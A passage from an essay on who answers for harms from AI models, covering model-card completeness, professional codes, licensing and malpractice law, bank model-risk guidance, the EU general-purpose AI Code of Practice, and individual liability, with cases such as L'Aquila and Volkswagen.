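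Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, report a much lower figure. They used an automated tool on 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each and found that the information expected in a model card was, on average, 19.5% complete. Only 39% of the models had a named dataset. The tool looks for particular fields, so it may miss limitations described in ordinary prose. Chae and colleagues searched for safety keywords, which can make a card look better than it is because a stock phrase counts as much as a test result.

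Modellers seem readier to describe how a model works than where it should not be used. In a sample of 100 model cards, *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found that over 90% covered the model's structure and test measures, but only about 60% mentioned out-of-scope uses. Even among the 18 cards for popular models that *Learning From the Best* (2026) examined closely, six had no section on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025) also found only a weak correlation between how complete a card was and how well the model performed.

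Language models may soon write model cards. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) is about this use, and *MetaGAI* offers a way to test systems that do it. This could save modellers hours of tedious work. But if nobody on the team has considered a generated sentence about the model's limitations, it does not express any modeller's beliefs. A modeller can make the sentence her own by checking it against her tests and correcting it, and she should then have to answer for it as if she had written it.

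There is less evidence on whether deployers read the cards, but a dispute in American medicine provides some. From January 2025, federally certified health-record software had to give its users 31 pieces of information about any predictive tool it supplied, including who paid for the tool, what data it learned from and how well it worked. The California Attorney General (2026) compared this to a nutrition label. In October 2026 ONC, the office that sets the rules, abolished the requirement, effective 28 December. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), one of ONC's reasons was that clinicians rarely opened the cards while treating patients.

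Most people who commented on the proposal opposed it. Some said the real readers were the hospital staff who buy software and check its safety. They have a point, because a doctor on a night shift can do little with the details of a training set, but a purchasing team can refuse the product. The cards could therefore still have been useful even though doctors ignored them. However, the commenters did not show that any hospital had rejected or changed a tool because of a card. Hospitals can still demand the information in their contracts, although small ones may lack the bargaining power.

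General-purpose models cause problems for both methods. Posterior Belief Assessment starts from a definite quantity, and a language model used for many different tasks has no such quantity. Its modellers cannot state a belief about every answer it might give, but they can report how often it failed in particular tests and under what conditions. A firm that builds a recruitment product from the model does have a definite question, such as how many qualified applicants the ranking will leave off the shortlist, and the firm's modellers can say what they expect and why.

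To do this, they need information from the developer that may not exist. Chae and colleagues describe a "hidden heritage" problem, in which developers train models partly on other models' outputs and rarely say so in any standard way. The recruitment firm might test three language models and be reassured when they agree, without knowing that two were trained partly on the third's outputs. In terms of the formula, the firm would be counting nearly the same evidence three times.

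### Whether disclosure moves responsibility to the user

Bird and colleagues hold the modeller accountable for her assessment first, and then anyone who relies on it when making a decision. The user answers for deciding to act on the estimate. The modeller still answers for whether she stated it properly, even if she has stated the uncertainty, because a user's acceptance does not make the estimate any more honest or competent.

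Disclosure changes who is to blame for some harms. If the clinic had known that the app found only 60% of cancers on dark skin and relied on it for dark-skinned patients anyway, it would be much more at fault than if it had seen only the overall figure. This is fair only if the clinic could understand the warning and act on it, for instance by sending those patients to a specialist. Disclosure excuses a developer less if it could easily have bought more photographs of dark skin and decided not to. The patient whose cancer the app missed probably never saw the card, so nobody can say that she accepted the risk.

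The person who receives the advice often passes it on in a different form. This happened in the Italian city of L'Aquila in 2009. On 31 March, a government commission of experts on major risks met to discuss a series of small tremors there. Days later, a magnitude 6.3 earthquake killed more than 300 people. Prosecutors charged six scientists and engineers with manslaughter, along with Bernardo De Bernardinis, the deputy head of Italy's civil protection agency, who had made reassuring public statements.

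In October 2012 a court convicted all seven and sentenced them to six years in prison. ScienceAlert explains that the judge blamed them for a "superficial, approximate and generic" analysis of the risk, not for failing to predict the earthquake. In 2014 an appeal court acquitted the six experts and cut the official's sentence to two years. The experts' lawyers had argued that prosecutors had not proved a clear causal link. Physics Today's *Italian scientists acquitted in L'Aquila earthquake case* (2015) reports that Italy's highest court upheld both decisions.

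One observer quoted in Physics World after the appeal found the result appropriate because the official had made the public statements that played down the risk. This fits the sensible principle that whoever changes the advice is responsible for the change. But the appeals prosecutor, Romolo Como, told Eos that it was "simplistic" to put all the responsibility for public communication on the official and his department. An adviser who hears an official turn "we cannot predict this" into "there is no danger" is well placed to object, and staying silent may be a failing even if it is not a crime. The acquittals cleared the experts of manslaughter, but did not establish that they had analysed the risk well or that they owed the city no explanation.

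A modeller's employer may change her account of the results before publishing it. Suppose she writes that a skin cancer app misses four in ten cancers on dark skin, and the marketing department changes this to "performance may vary between patients". The company is responsible for the change, and her original wording is the best evidence that she met her duty. If she sees the new version and says nothing, she has less of an excuse, although how much she could have achieved by objecting depends on the firm.

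The convictions at L'Aquila also alarmed scientists elsewhere. According to the Science Media Centre's *Italy quake experts cleared of manslaughter*, international bodies said that the risk of litigation might deter experts from advising governments. Those who continued to advise would have a reason to hedge everything they said. Modellers could respond in the same way if a precise statement of uncertainty could be used as evidence against them while a vague one kept them safe.

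Chae and colleagues found that developers often write vague warnings in the safety sections of model cards, such as that a model "may generate harmful content", without explaining how anyone tested it, what went wrong, or what kinds of misuse make its safeguards fail. Such a warning is true of almost every language model, so it doesn't help a deployer choose between two of them, but the developer can still cite it in its own defence after almost any accident. A warning should count in a modeller's favour only if it is specific enough for its reader to act on. For example, a clinic that reads "Misses 40% of cancers on dark skin in our tests" knows which patients need a second examination.

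## Whether modellers should be bound by professional standards

A modeller who writes "Misses 40% of cancers on dark skin in our tests" may lose the sale to a competitor who writes that performance may vary. Her manager therefore has a reason to prefer the vaguer wording, and she has no rule to cite against him. Doctors, accountants and actuaries have such rules, which also bind their colleagues and which an employer can't waive. Several writers think modellers should have them too, but disagree about how strict the rules should be and who should enforce them.

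### What makes an occupation a profession

In 1992 a federal court in New Jersey ruled that software developers were not professionals. "A profession is not a business," the judge wrote, in a passage quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Software Professionals, Malpractice Law, and Codes of Ethics*. The judge listed the features of a profession, which software developers lacked: long formal training, a licence to practise, a code of ethics stricter than the market's, discipline for members who break it, and a duty to put social responsibility before money. According to the article, every US court to consider the question had reached the same conclusion.

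The list goes back to sociologists of the early twentieth century, who noted what medicine, law and the clergy had in common. Later critics complained that it merely described the occupations that already had prestige. The marks are still useful for thinking about accountability, because they provide much of what Bovens's definition requires: someone to judge the work, a standard to judge it by, and consequences.

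| Mark | Medicine | AI modelling in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | A degree, examinations and a licence | Many modellers have relevant degrees, but nobody needs a degree or a licence to do the work |
| Duty to the public | Doctors must put the patient's interests first | Voluntary codes mention the public, but an employee's enforceable duties are mainly to her employer |
| Discipline | A board can suspend a doctor or end her career | An employer can dismiss a modeller and a society can expel her, but she can carry on working elsewhere |
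| Standard of care | Detailed guidelines, which experts explain in court | A few common practices, such as keeping some data back for testing |

There are signs of more agreement on the last of these. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, sees industry standards emerging for risk analysis, outside audits and red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. But these are mostly things a company arranges, and the standards for them don't specify how many patients with dark skin an individual modeller should include in her test photographs.

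### Oaths and codes

The mildest proposal is an oath. Emanuel Derman and Paul Wilmott, two specialists in mathematical finance, published one in their *Financial Modelers' Manifesto* in January 2009, during a financial crisis that bad models had helped to cause. Modellers who take it promise not to give users false comfort about a model's accuracy and to state its assumptions and oversights. They also acknowledge that their work may affect society in ways they cannot comprehend. More recently, TIME's *AI Engineers Need Their Own Hippocratic Oath. Here's What It Should Say* proposed a pledge for AI engineers, inspired by the ceremony at which new medical students receive their white coats. An oath may help someone who already wants to be honest stay honest, but it doesn't make anyone responsible for checking.

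Codes of ethics go into more detail. The best known in computing belongs to the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a society for people who work in the field, which adopted its first code in 1972 and revised it in 1992 and 2018. Under the 2018 version, members should take extraordinary care over the risks of machine-learning systems. If nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, its makers should keep reassessing them while it is in use, or not deploy it. Where misuse is predictable, the best option under the code may be not to build the system.

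A group led by the computer scientist Keith Miller drew up five rules about moral responsibility for "computing artifacts", which include trained models. Under the first, the people who design, develop or deploy an artifact share responsibility for its foreseeable effects with those who knowingly use it. Under the second, each person's share does not shrink just because more people are involved. Under the others, people are responsible for how they knowingly use an artifact, and designers should make a reasonable effort to consider the social setting and must not deceive users about an artifact's foreseeable effects.

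Under these rules, a modeller cannot excuse herself by saying that somebody else chose the use, at least if she could have foreseen it. The rules are much less help in deciding which uses she could have foreseen. Someone who built a general-purpose language model could follow all five conscientiously and still not know which of many possible misuses to test for.

McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested experimentally whether reading the ACM code affects decisions. They recruited 63 students from a software engineering course and paid a survey firm to find 105 American developers with at least five years' experience. Each participant imagined joining a company as its lead developer. A randomly selected group of 29 students and 49 professionals read that the ACM code was central to the company's culture,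 and saw a short version with a link to the full text. The rest read only that the company had strong ethical standards.

Everyone then considered the same 11 dilemmas, seven of which came from questions that programmers had posted online. For each, they picked one of two actions or said they were unsure. Seeing the code made no statistically significant difference to how either students or professionals answered any of the dilemmas.

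One dilemma was about software that cheats an official test, as Volkswagen's did by reducing a diesel car's emissions only when it detected an inspection. Of the professionals who had seen the code of ethics, 21 of 49 (43%) said they would write such software, as did 21 of the 56 (38%) who had not seen it. Because the groups were small, the 95% confidence interval for the code's effect on this share runs from a fall of about 13 percentage points to a rise of about 24, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

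The comparison group was also told that ethics mattered at the company, so the experiment compared the code with a general reminder to behave well rather than with no mention of ethics. Participants risked nothing by their answers, whereas a real developer might lose her job for refusing. McNamara and colleagues report that several studies in other fields found that people make fewer unethical decisions when there is a code, while others found no effect.

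None of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal afterwards had been willing to write the cheating software, compared with 12 of the other 44. They may have remembered the story because they already cared more about ethics. Still, the result suggests that teaching modellers about the risk score that predicted cost instead of need might do more good than giving them a list of principles.

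### Whether AI is too unlike medicine

By 2019, at least 84 initiatives had published ethical principles for AI, many of which resembled the principles of medical ethics. In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, Mittelstadt (2019) argues that what works for doctors may not work for AI developers, because AI development lacks four things that medicine has.

A doctor and patient both want the patient to get better, and the doctor has a fiduciary duty, meaning a legal duty to act in the patient's interests. A modeller working on a lending system has nobody in the patient's position. The bank wants profit, the applicant wants a loan, and the modeller's employer wants to keep the bank as a customer.

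AI development also lacks medicine's long history of learning from its failures, such as the Nazi experiments that led to the Nuremberg Code on research with human subjects. It has no proven way to turn principles into decisions. A modeller who agrees that her skin-cancer app should be fair still has to choose between finding the same share of cancers on light and dark skin and giving both groups the same rate of false alarms. Finally, AI development has no strong legal and professional ways to hold people to account.

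Mittelstadt adds that a doctor often sees the results of a decision quickly, while a modeller may never learn about them. He cites evidence that people behave worse when they are far from their potential victims.

Sharma (2025), a law professor who wants AI engineers to need a licence, would answer that medicine also began without these advantages. In the mid-1800s, perhaps half of Harvard's medical students could not write, and some surgeons picked up dropped instruments and carried on operating. So many patients sued that doctors had to raise their standards, and licences, better schools and shared guidelines followed. If so, modellers' lack of a professional history is a reason to start building one, although this would do little for people harmed by models in the meantime.

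Accounting is a better answer to the point about common aims. A company pays the accountant who examines its books, but the company and its investors may want very different things from the result. After several financial crises, accountants came under pressure to put investors' interests ahead of their clients' wishes, and courts began to let some outsiders sue them. So a profession can owe duties to people who are not its clients and do not share its clients' aims, if a rule limits what clients can ask for. In the same way, a modeller paid by a bank could owe loan applicants honest testing.

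Mittelstadt's argument about vagueness is harder to answer, but it counts against principles that no institution supports. He accepts that an established profession would be the best place to settle conflicts between principles by debate.

### How actuaries handle models

Actuaries, who calculate risks for insurers and pension funds, already have working rules for careful modelling. The Actuarial Standards Board's *Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 56* covers anyone who designs, selects, modifies or uses a model while doing actuarial work in the United States, if the output could materially affect the people relying on it. It took effect in October 2020, after a decade of work and four public drafts. An actuary who disregards it risks discipline by her professional body.

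The whole standard depends on the model's intended purpose, meaning the question the model addresses in a particular assignment. An actuary who builds a model should confirm that it can serve that purpose. An actuary who selects a model should confirm that it reasonably meets the purpose, and one who uses a model should make reasonable efforts to check that its data, structure and testing suit the purpose. The actuary's report should state the purpose, along with any important limitations and known weaknesses.

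An actuary who applied these rules to the hospital risk score would have had to ask whether predicting cost was a suitable way to find the patients who most needed extra help. She might still have answered wrongly, but her written reasons would have shown whether she had considered unequal access to care.

The rule on models built by others also fits the AI supply chain well. The board's first modelling standard, in 2000, dealt with this problem because insurers were setting prices with earthquake and hurricane models that actuaries had not built and could not fully judge. Under the current rule, an actuary who relies on someone else's model and has limited ability to find out how it works should disclose how far she relies on it. She should also make a reasonable attempt to learn what its developer intended it for, how it works in general, what its output is most sensitive to, and its main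 strengths and limitations.

The modeller who builds a recruitment product on a closed language model is in a similar position. She cannot inspect the weights, but she can state in writing that she has not, find out what the supplier intended the model for, and test how much an applicant's ranking changes when the same career is described in different words. Her customers would then know that she does not understand the model's inner workings, and she could not later use this as an excuse for not testing.

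The standard covers only the work the actuary is responsible for, which may be a whole model or a small part of one. She may also state that someone else chose an assumption and that she takes no responsibility for it. This is fair to a person with one job in a large team, but it could leave gaps in responsibility between the parts. Much of the standard also relies on professional judgement. For instance, she should "consider" keeping documentation in a form that would let another actuary assess her work, so a modeller under time pressure might decide against it.

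The actuarial approach is better suited to people who adapt or use a model than to those who train a general-purpose one. An actuary writes for intended users, whom she has identified as able to rely on her output, but the team that trains a language model cannot identify most of its users.

### Certificates and licences

A voluntary certificate lets a modeller show that she has met a standard, but others can still work without one. The Royal Statistical Society and other British bodies already certify data scientists this way. An expelled member loses the certificate but can still build models, so the scheme's influence depends on whether employers and customers care about certification.

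Clients sometimes prefer suppliers who meet industry standards. Sharma describes how the US Green Building Council, which is run by people in the industry, rates buildings for their environmental performance. Clients began to want greener buildings, so builders sought higher ratings and shared their methods. Hospitals might likewise prefer suppliers with certified modellers. Certification would help job applicants less, because they may not know that software ranks them, and the employers who choose it may care more about saving recruiters' time.

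Sharma would go further and require a licence for building commercial AI products. Her main example is the rush to build AI tools during the COVID-19 pandemic. Hundreds appeared within months, and some were built, tested and put into use within four weeks. Reviewers concluded that none of the tools was ready for use on patients, although hospitals were already using some. The reviewers found basic errors in training and testing, which would count as malpractice under Sharma's scheme.

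Sharma proposes a federal board of engineers and members of the public that would decide who could practise. It would set technical and ethical rules for particular fields, investigate complaints, and be able to fine engineers, order retraining or take away their licences. Sharma wants the rules to be as thorough as the American psychiatrists' manual of mental disorders, which thousands of experts spent six years preparing and testing.

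The licence would also give a modeller a reason to refuse orders to do poor work. A hospital can't order a doctor to see twice as many patients if she would then treat them badly, because that would be malpractice. A licensed modeller could refuse on the same grounds to skip a test, although whether she kept her job would also depend on employment law.

Sharma wants whoever gives final approval to an AI product to be responsible for all of it, from its data to its red-teaming, to stop engineers from blaming each other. Sharma borrows this rule from construction. In 1981 two walkways collapsed in the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, killing 114 people. An engineer had approved an unsafe change by word of mouth, assuming that whoever was in charge of that part would catch any mistake. He argued that each engineer was responsible only for his own work, but the American Society of Civil Engineers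 found that the engineer whose seal approves the final design is responsible for all of it.

This approach is nearly the opposite of the actuaries', and it deals better with harm that no single person's work explains. Whoever adapted the skin-cancer app could appoint one engineer to approve it for a named clinic, and she could demand separate results for light and dark skin before signing. The approach is much less reasonable for a general-purpose model, because no engineer can vouch for every use. If managers could release the product without the engineer's signature, she would also become one of Elish's crumple zones.

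Sharma would exempt academic researchers and open-source contributors, since they do not sell products to the public. This protects students and hobbyists, but some of the most harmful tools come from such projects, and the contributors to the deepfake software would need no licence. A hospital could also adopt a research model that nobody with a licence had examined, unless the law required a licensed person to approve it before its use on patients.

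Licensing has a mixed record in other occupations. Almost a third of American workers need a licence, and critics say many of these schemes mainly protect existing workers from competition. Cosmetologists need on average ten times as many days of training as emergency medical technicians. Medical boards are often too short of staff and money to monitor doctors properly. To avoid these problems, Sharma proposes a well-funded board without a majority of practising engineers, and enforcement by a separate agency such as the Federal Trade Commission. These measures would help, but they would also make the scheme more expensive, and small firms would struggle most with the cost.

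### Malpractice and the opinion of peers

In ordinary negligence cases, a court asks whether the person who caused the harm took reasonable care. If a home inspector follows the industry's checklist and misses a serious fault, an American jury may decide that following the checklist was not reasonable care. For doctors and lawyers, however, the jury asks only whether they followed the accepted practices of their profession, a test that American lawyers call customary care.

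The English test for whether a doctor was negligent comes from the case of John Bolam, who suffered fractures in 1954 while receiving electric shock treatment for depression. His doctor had not given him a muscle relaxant, and nobody had held him down. Doctors disagreed about whether either precaution was wise. The hospital won in 1957, after the judge told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if he follows a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts, even if other doctors would have acted differently.

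Krook applies the Bolam test to AI developers and notes that following accepted practice protects them only if the practice stands up to "logical scrutiny". English courts apply the test to skilled work in general, so a modeller there would not first have to prove that she belonged to a profession.

The test works best when a field has settled on a few sound practices. Suppose half of all respected modellers report a skin-cancer app's results separately by skin tone, and the other half give a single figure because percentages for small groups are unreliable. The test would clear a modeller who followed either practice, since both have responsible supporters, but later modellers would get no guidance on which to choose. For a technique only six months old, there may be no body of opinion, and the judge would have to decide without one.

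Logical scrutiny of professional practice helps in the clearest cases. If a check takes an afternoon and could reveal that an app misses four in ten cancers on dark skin, a court could reject the practice of skipping it, however common. American juries have less freedom to reject common practice in malpractice cases, so a standard of customary care could protect a whole industry with bad habits. According to Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, modellers may face far greater liability if courts judge them by reasonable care instead.

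The legal scholar Bryan Choi has proposed a test for who should be judged by professional standards that does not depend on degrees or licences. He would apply these standards to work that society needs but that requires judgement and often turns out badly because the science is uncertain. A surgeon who takes on desperate cases will lose some patients, and jurors may be too quick to blame her. An electrician whose wiring starts a fire needs less protection, because electricians largely agree on how to wire a house safely.

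Choi thinks that ordinary software developers meet these conditions, but in *AI Malpractice* (2024) he is less sure about people who build AI models. Programmers design software line by line, whereas modellers pick a structure, a few settings and the data, usually from options that have worked before, and the computer does the rest. Modellers' errors are also easier to measure. Choi therefore expects experts to agree eventually on much of the work, at which point the ordinary standard of reasonable care would be enough. He also judged in 2024 that society could still manage without AI, so for now he favours liability without proof of fault.

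His description suits a model that sorts photographs more than one that answers any question people type, because no single error rate covers a language model's advice on debt, divorce and chest pain. The hardest judgements also often concern matters other than the settings, such as whether to predict cost or need and whether 94% is good enough. Competent modellers may disagree about these for years. The claim that society could manage without AI also weakens as hospitals and banks come to depend on it.

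Sharma believes that courts will not defer to AI engineers' customs until the engineers have licences and mandatory standards. Choi replies that these are neither necessary nor sufficient. Malpractice law developed when medicine and law were disorganised and had little prestige, and many occupations have since acquired the usual marks of a profession without gaining the courts' deference. Choi's account of the history is better, but the New Jersey judge counted the lack of a licence against software developers, so Sharma may be right about how American courts will behave.

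Malpractice law has an advantage over most company promises because professionals can't use contract terms to escape it. A developer that disclaims all responsibility in its terms of use could not disclaim liability for a licensed modeller's carelessness. This is alarming for the modeller, who may earn a small fraction of what a harmful product brings in. Sharma expects employers to pay for modellers' insurance, as hospitals do for doctors.

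### A licence when AI writes the code

Sharma lets the licensing board define AI engineering. She is confident that it includes training a model, but less confident that it includes compiling the data or running the tests. Now that AI writes much of the code and does a growing share of the research, a licence to write code would cover less and less of the important work.

Code is only one source of risk. Choi points out that modellers mostly use ready-made software and that the data largely determine how a model behaves. Flawless code would not have fixed the hospital risk score, because the mistake was to predict cost. A licence could instead cover a few decisions: what the model should predict, whether the data and tests are good enough for the purpose, what the documentation says, and whether the product is ready for release. Unlicensed colleagues and AI agents could do the preparatory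 work, much as nurse practitioners now do work that only doctors used to do.

The actuaries' rule on other people's models is a sensible starting point for AI-written code. Under it, the modeller would disclose how much of the code nobody had read, learn in outline how it works, and test what it produces. But an AI agent's explanation of its own code may be wrong, and if the same agent also writes the tests, a single misunderstanding can affect both the code and the tests. Suppose the agent misreads a requirement to find 94% of cancers as a requirement to sort 94% of photographs correctly. If only one photograph in twenty shows a cancer, an app that finds no cancers would score 95% and pass. The modeller should therefore choose some test cases herself and work out the correct answers by hand.

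A modeller who signs off on changes also needs enough time to review them. If she has to approve 200 AI-written changes in an eight-hour day, she has less than two and a half minutes for each, and a hospital would learn almost nothing from her signature. A licensing board would therefore have to limit how much one person may sign for.

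## Dividing responsibility between the firm and the employee

There are good reasons for a firm to answer for harm before its modellers do. If a modeller has to approve 200 changes in a day, that is because her employer decided how many people to hire and when to release the product. The employer also knows things she doesn't, such as who has bought the model, how heavily they use it and what they have complained about. It keeps the profits, and it can pay compensation that would bankrupt almost any of its employees.

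But holding only the firm to account may not change how it behaves. Under the EU's AI Act, a fine on the developer of a general-purpose model cannot exceed 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €10 billion risks at most €300 million. If it thinks there is a 5% chance that regulators will discover a skipped safety test, the expected fine is €15 million, which may be far less than it would lose by releasing the model a month late. A higher limit would deter rich companies but not poor ones. A start-up worth €20 million cannot pay more than that under any law, so with the same 5% chance of discovery, no fine would deter it from skipping a test if doing so gained it more than €1 million. The legal scholar John Coffee called this problem the "deterrence trap" in 1981.

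Shareholders bear the cost of a fine, and the manager who cancelled the test may have left with a bonus. Companies often settle such cases without admitting anything, so nobody has to say why the test was cancelled. In Bovens's terms, the company has then faced a consequence without giving an account. Only people can explain a decision, so someone has to work out which people in the firm owe the explanation, and whether any of them should also pay or be punished.

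### When an employee is still personally liable

In most legal systems, an employer has to pay for the wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. English-speaking lawyers call this vicarious liability. If a modeller leaves dark skin out of her tests and a patient can show that this was negligent, the patient can claim from the company without proving that any manager was also negligent.

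The rule usually does not cover independent contractors, so a freelance statistician is liable for her own mistakes. It also does not cover an employee who is pursuing a private grudge. In 2014 an auditor at the British supermarket chain Morrisons, angry about a disciplinary matter, published the payroll records of almost 100,000 colleagues. The UK Supreme Court decided in 2020 that Morrisons was not liable, because he was pursuing a personal vendetta rather than doing his job.

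Vicarious liability lets an injured person sue the employer as well as the employee, who remains liable. People normally sue the company because it has the money, but they may turn to the employee if the company cannot pay. In *Merrett v Babb*, an English case from 2001, a surveyor had carelessly valued a house for a mortgage lender. His firm's owner had since gone bankrupt and its insurance had ended, so the buyer sued the surveyor personally and won. A modeller at a failed start-up could face a similar claim, though a court would first have to find that she owed the injured person a duty of care. That duty is harder to show for someone who tuned a general-purpose model than for a surveyor who knew that one particular buyer would rely on him.

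An employer that has paid compensation for an employee's mistake may even try to recover the money from the employee. In 1957 the House of Lords allowed such a claim against a lorry driver who had reversed into his father, a colleague. The decision was so unpopular that British insurers agreed not to bring these claims unless the employee had colluded or acted wilfully. German courts excuse employees for slight carelessness and divide the cost for ordinary carelessness. California generally makes employers cover losses that employees incur by doing their jobs. These rules suit modelling well because some errors are inevitable in a business that sells predictions, and the company can include their cost in its prices, which a salaried modeller cannot do.

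### How banks separate building a model from approving it

American banks use models to grant loans, price investments and decide how much money to hold against losses. For 15 years, they had detailed guidance on who should be accountable for these models. That guidance, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), better known as SR 11-7, came from the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks.

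Under SR 11-7, the lending department would normally own a model that scores loan applications, and the model's owner had "ultimate accountability" for its use and performance. The modellers were supposed to document their choices, show where the model performed poorly, and justify any proxy data. The model then went to validators who had not built it, did not use it and had no stake in its approval. Risk-control staff managed that review and had the authority to restrict the model's use. Internal auditors checked whether the arrangement worked, and the board was ultimately responsible for it. Had these rules applied to the hospital risk score, someone other than the modellers would have had to accept the reasons for predicting cost.

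The regulators wanted the reviewers to provide "effective challenge", meaning criticism from informed people who can get a model changed. A reviewer who understands a model may still fail to get it changed if her bonus depends on its launch or no senior manager listens to her. The regulators also warned banks against relying on the model's users for criticism, since users seldom complain about errors in their own favour.

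Separate reviewers can still miss a modeller's mistake. In 2012 a trading unit at JPMorgan Chase lost about $6.2 billion. Early that year, the bank's reviewers had approved a new model for estimating how much the unit could lose on a bad day, even though someone had to copy data between spreadsheets by hand. The bank's own inquiry later found that a formula in the model divided by the sum of two rates when the modeller had meant to divide by their average. This halved the result and probably made the unit's trades look safer than they were. The modeller, who had never built a model of this kind before, could explain the formula, but only his managers could explain why he got less support than he asked for.

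On 17 April 2026, US regulators replaced SR 11-7 with shorter guidance, SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* still calls for effective challenge from independent experts and for banks to specify who is responsible for each stage of a model's life, but it omits the earlier passages on the board's duties and the model owner's ultimate accountability. The regulators now consider the rigour of a review more important than how the bank organises it. They expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), supervisors will not criticise a bank for failing to follow the guidance, but they can still act if poor management of models leads a bank to break the law or operate unsafely.

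The regulators have a point about organisation, since JPMorgan's reviewers belonged to a separate group and still missed the error. But an outsider can check more easily whether a model's builder and reviewer have different bosses than whether the review was rigorous. A modeller also needs more courage than a stranger would to criticise her own manager's favourite project.

The new guidance does not apply to generative or agentic AI, which the regulators call "novel and rapidly evolving". It therefore covers a formula that sets the interest rate on a loan, but not a language model that drafts a loan refusal letter. American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* complains that bankers must answer many of the questions about such systems themselves. The OCC said in April that the regulators planned to ask for information about how banks use generative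 and agentic AI.

### Four responsibilities in the EU Code

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", and a voluntary Code of Practice, published in 2025, explains how they can do so. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* lists risks ranging from major accidents to the loss of human control over AI.

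Under Commitment 8 of the Code, which *AI Act Documents* reproduces, a developer has to define and allocate four responsibilities. It can do this in whatever way suits its structure, but regulators will presume that it has met this part of the commitment if it follows the Code's own allocation:

| Responsibility | Who holds it under the Code's own allocation | Nearest equivalent in SR 11-7 |
|---|---|---|
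| Oversight of how the company manages the risks | A committee of the board, or an independent body | The board |
| Ownership, which means managing the risks and the response to serious incidents | Executives who run research or products, and managers below them | The model's owner |
| Support and monitoring, including risk assessments | An executive who does not run research or products, such as a chief risk officer | Risk-control staff |
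| Assurance that the measures are adequate | Someone like a head of internal audit, with outside auditors where appropriate | Internal audit |

The head of research is responsible for the risks because research creates them, and so cannot dismiss safety as another department's problem. Someone else has to monitor those risks, because the head of research would otherwise be judging their own work. Smaller companies may simplify the arrangement, for example by giving oversight to one board member instead of a committee.

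The Code assigns responsibility down to the managers who oversee particular research areas or products, and does not name ordinary modellers. This seems fair. A modeller who tested whether a model could help someone make a weapon should be able to explain the test, but the executive who owns the risk should explain why the company released the model after seeing the result. The company also has to give the people it makes responsible staff, money, information and computing power, which makes it harder to appoint someone merely to take the blame. However, Commitment 8 does not expressly give the chief risk officer power to stop a release, whereas SR 11-7 gave a bank's control staff authority to restrict a model.

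In October 2026, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* interpreted Commitment 8. It concentrates on the four responsibilities, where clarification is most needed. It reads the wording together with related law and the commitment's purpose, and compares the result with good practice in other safety-critical industries. It gives developers a list of priorities and a detailed checklist. A developer's safety and security framework, which sets out how it manages systemic risks, also has to describe how it allocates responsibility. This is close to what Thompson wanted, since the company has to name the responsible people before anything goes wrong.

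According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), a developer may rely on the Code to show that it complies with the Act, but following the Code does not fulfil its legal duties. The EU's AI Office has been able to enforce those duties since 2 August 2026. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reports that the office sent developers its first formal requests three weeks later.

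*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) includes similar roles in its criteria, such as an executive risk officer with sufficient resources, an internal audit function and a board committee that oversees decisions about risk. Many of these criteria concern what a company's framework includes, so a company could satisfy them with a well-written document even if its risk officer never changed a decision.

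American companies have made looser commitments. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed with the White House in December 2026 on dates for safety measures. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to have an independent committee of its board meet to review compliance.

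These promises are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline. The promises cover monitoring, assurance and, more tentatively, oversight, but none of the published commitments requires an executive to be responsible for the risks. If an auditor finds that a model is unsafe, the company may therefore still have to work out who should have prevented it. Each company also hires its own auditor, which gives the auditor a commercial reason to please it.

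### When to punish an individual

In August 2017 an American judge sentenced James Liang, an engineer at Volkswagen, to 40 months in prison and fined him $200,000. Liang had worked since 2006 on a diesel engine for the American market. When he and his colleagues realised that the engine could not meet the emissions limits, they designed software to detect and cheat official tests. Liang later attended meetings at which colleagues assured regulators that the cars complied. He pleaded guilty and cooperated with the prosecutors, who asked for a slightly shorter sentence and a much smaller fine. His lawyer blamed misguided loyalty to the company.

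Liang did not decide to sell the cars, and he probably could not have stopped the project by himself. Volkswagen might have found another engineer to do his part. These facts would reduce the responsibility of a modeller whose employer had misused her honest work. They do little to reduce Liang's, because he knew that the software was for cheating and could have stopped contributing to the project without having the authority to cancel it.

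Another engineer might have written only the code that detects when a car is on a test rig. Such code has legitimate uses, since a car's stability control can malfunction if some wheels spin while the others stand still. If nobody told her that a colleague would use the signal to control emissions, she contributed to the fraud unknowingly. She should still explain what she wrote and what she thought it was for. She would deserve blame if she had guessed the truth and avoided asking, much as one of the deepfake project's leaders tried not to read the incriminating part of his crash reports.

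A modeller would be in Liang's position if she obtained a regulator's secret test questions and trained a model on them so that it would pass. If she honestly reported 94% accuracy but never thought to check different skin tones, she was only careless. That might justify retraining her or, in a bad case, dismissing her, and the company should compensate the patients. If she went to prison for it, other modellers would have a strong reason to hide their mistakes. The difficult cases are in between. Suppose she knows that the app misses 40% of cancers on dark skin but signs a statement that it works equally well for everyone, hoping that no harm will result. Criminal lawyers call this recklessness, and punishment seems defensible if the likely harm is serious.

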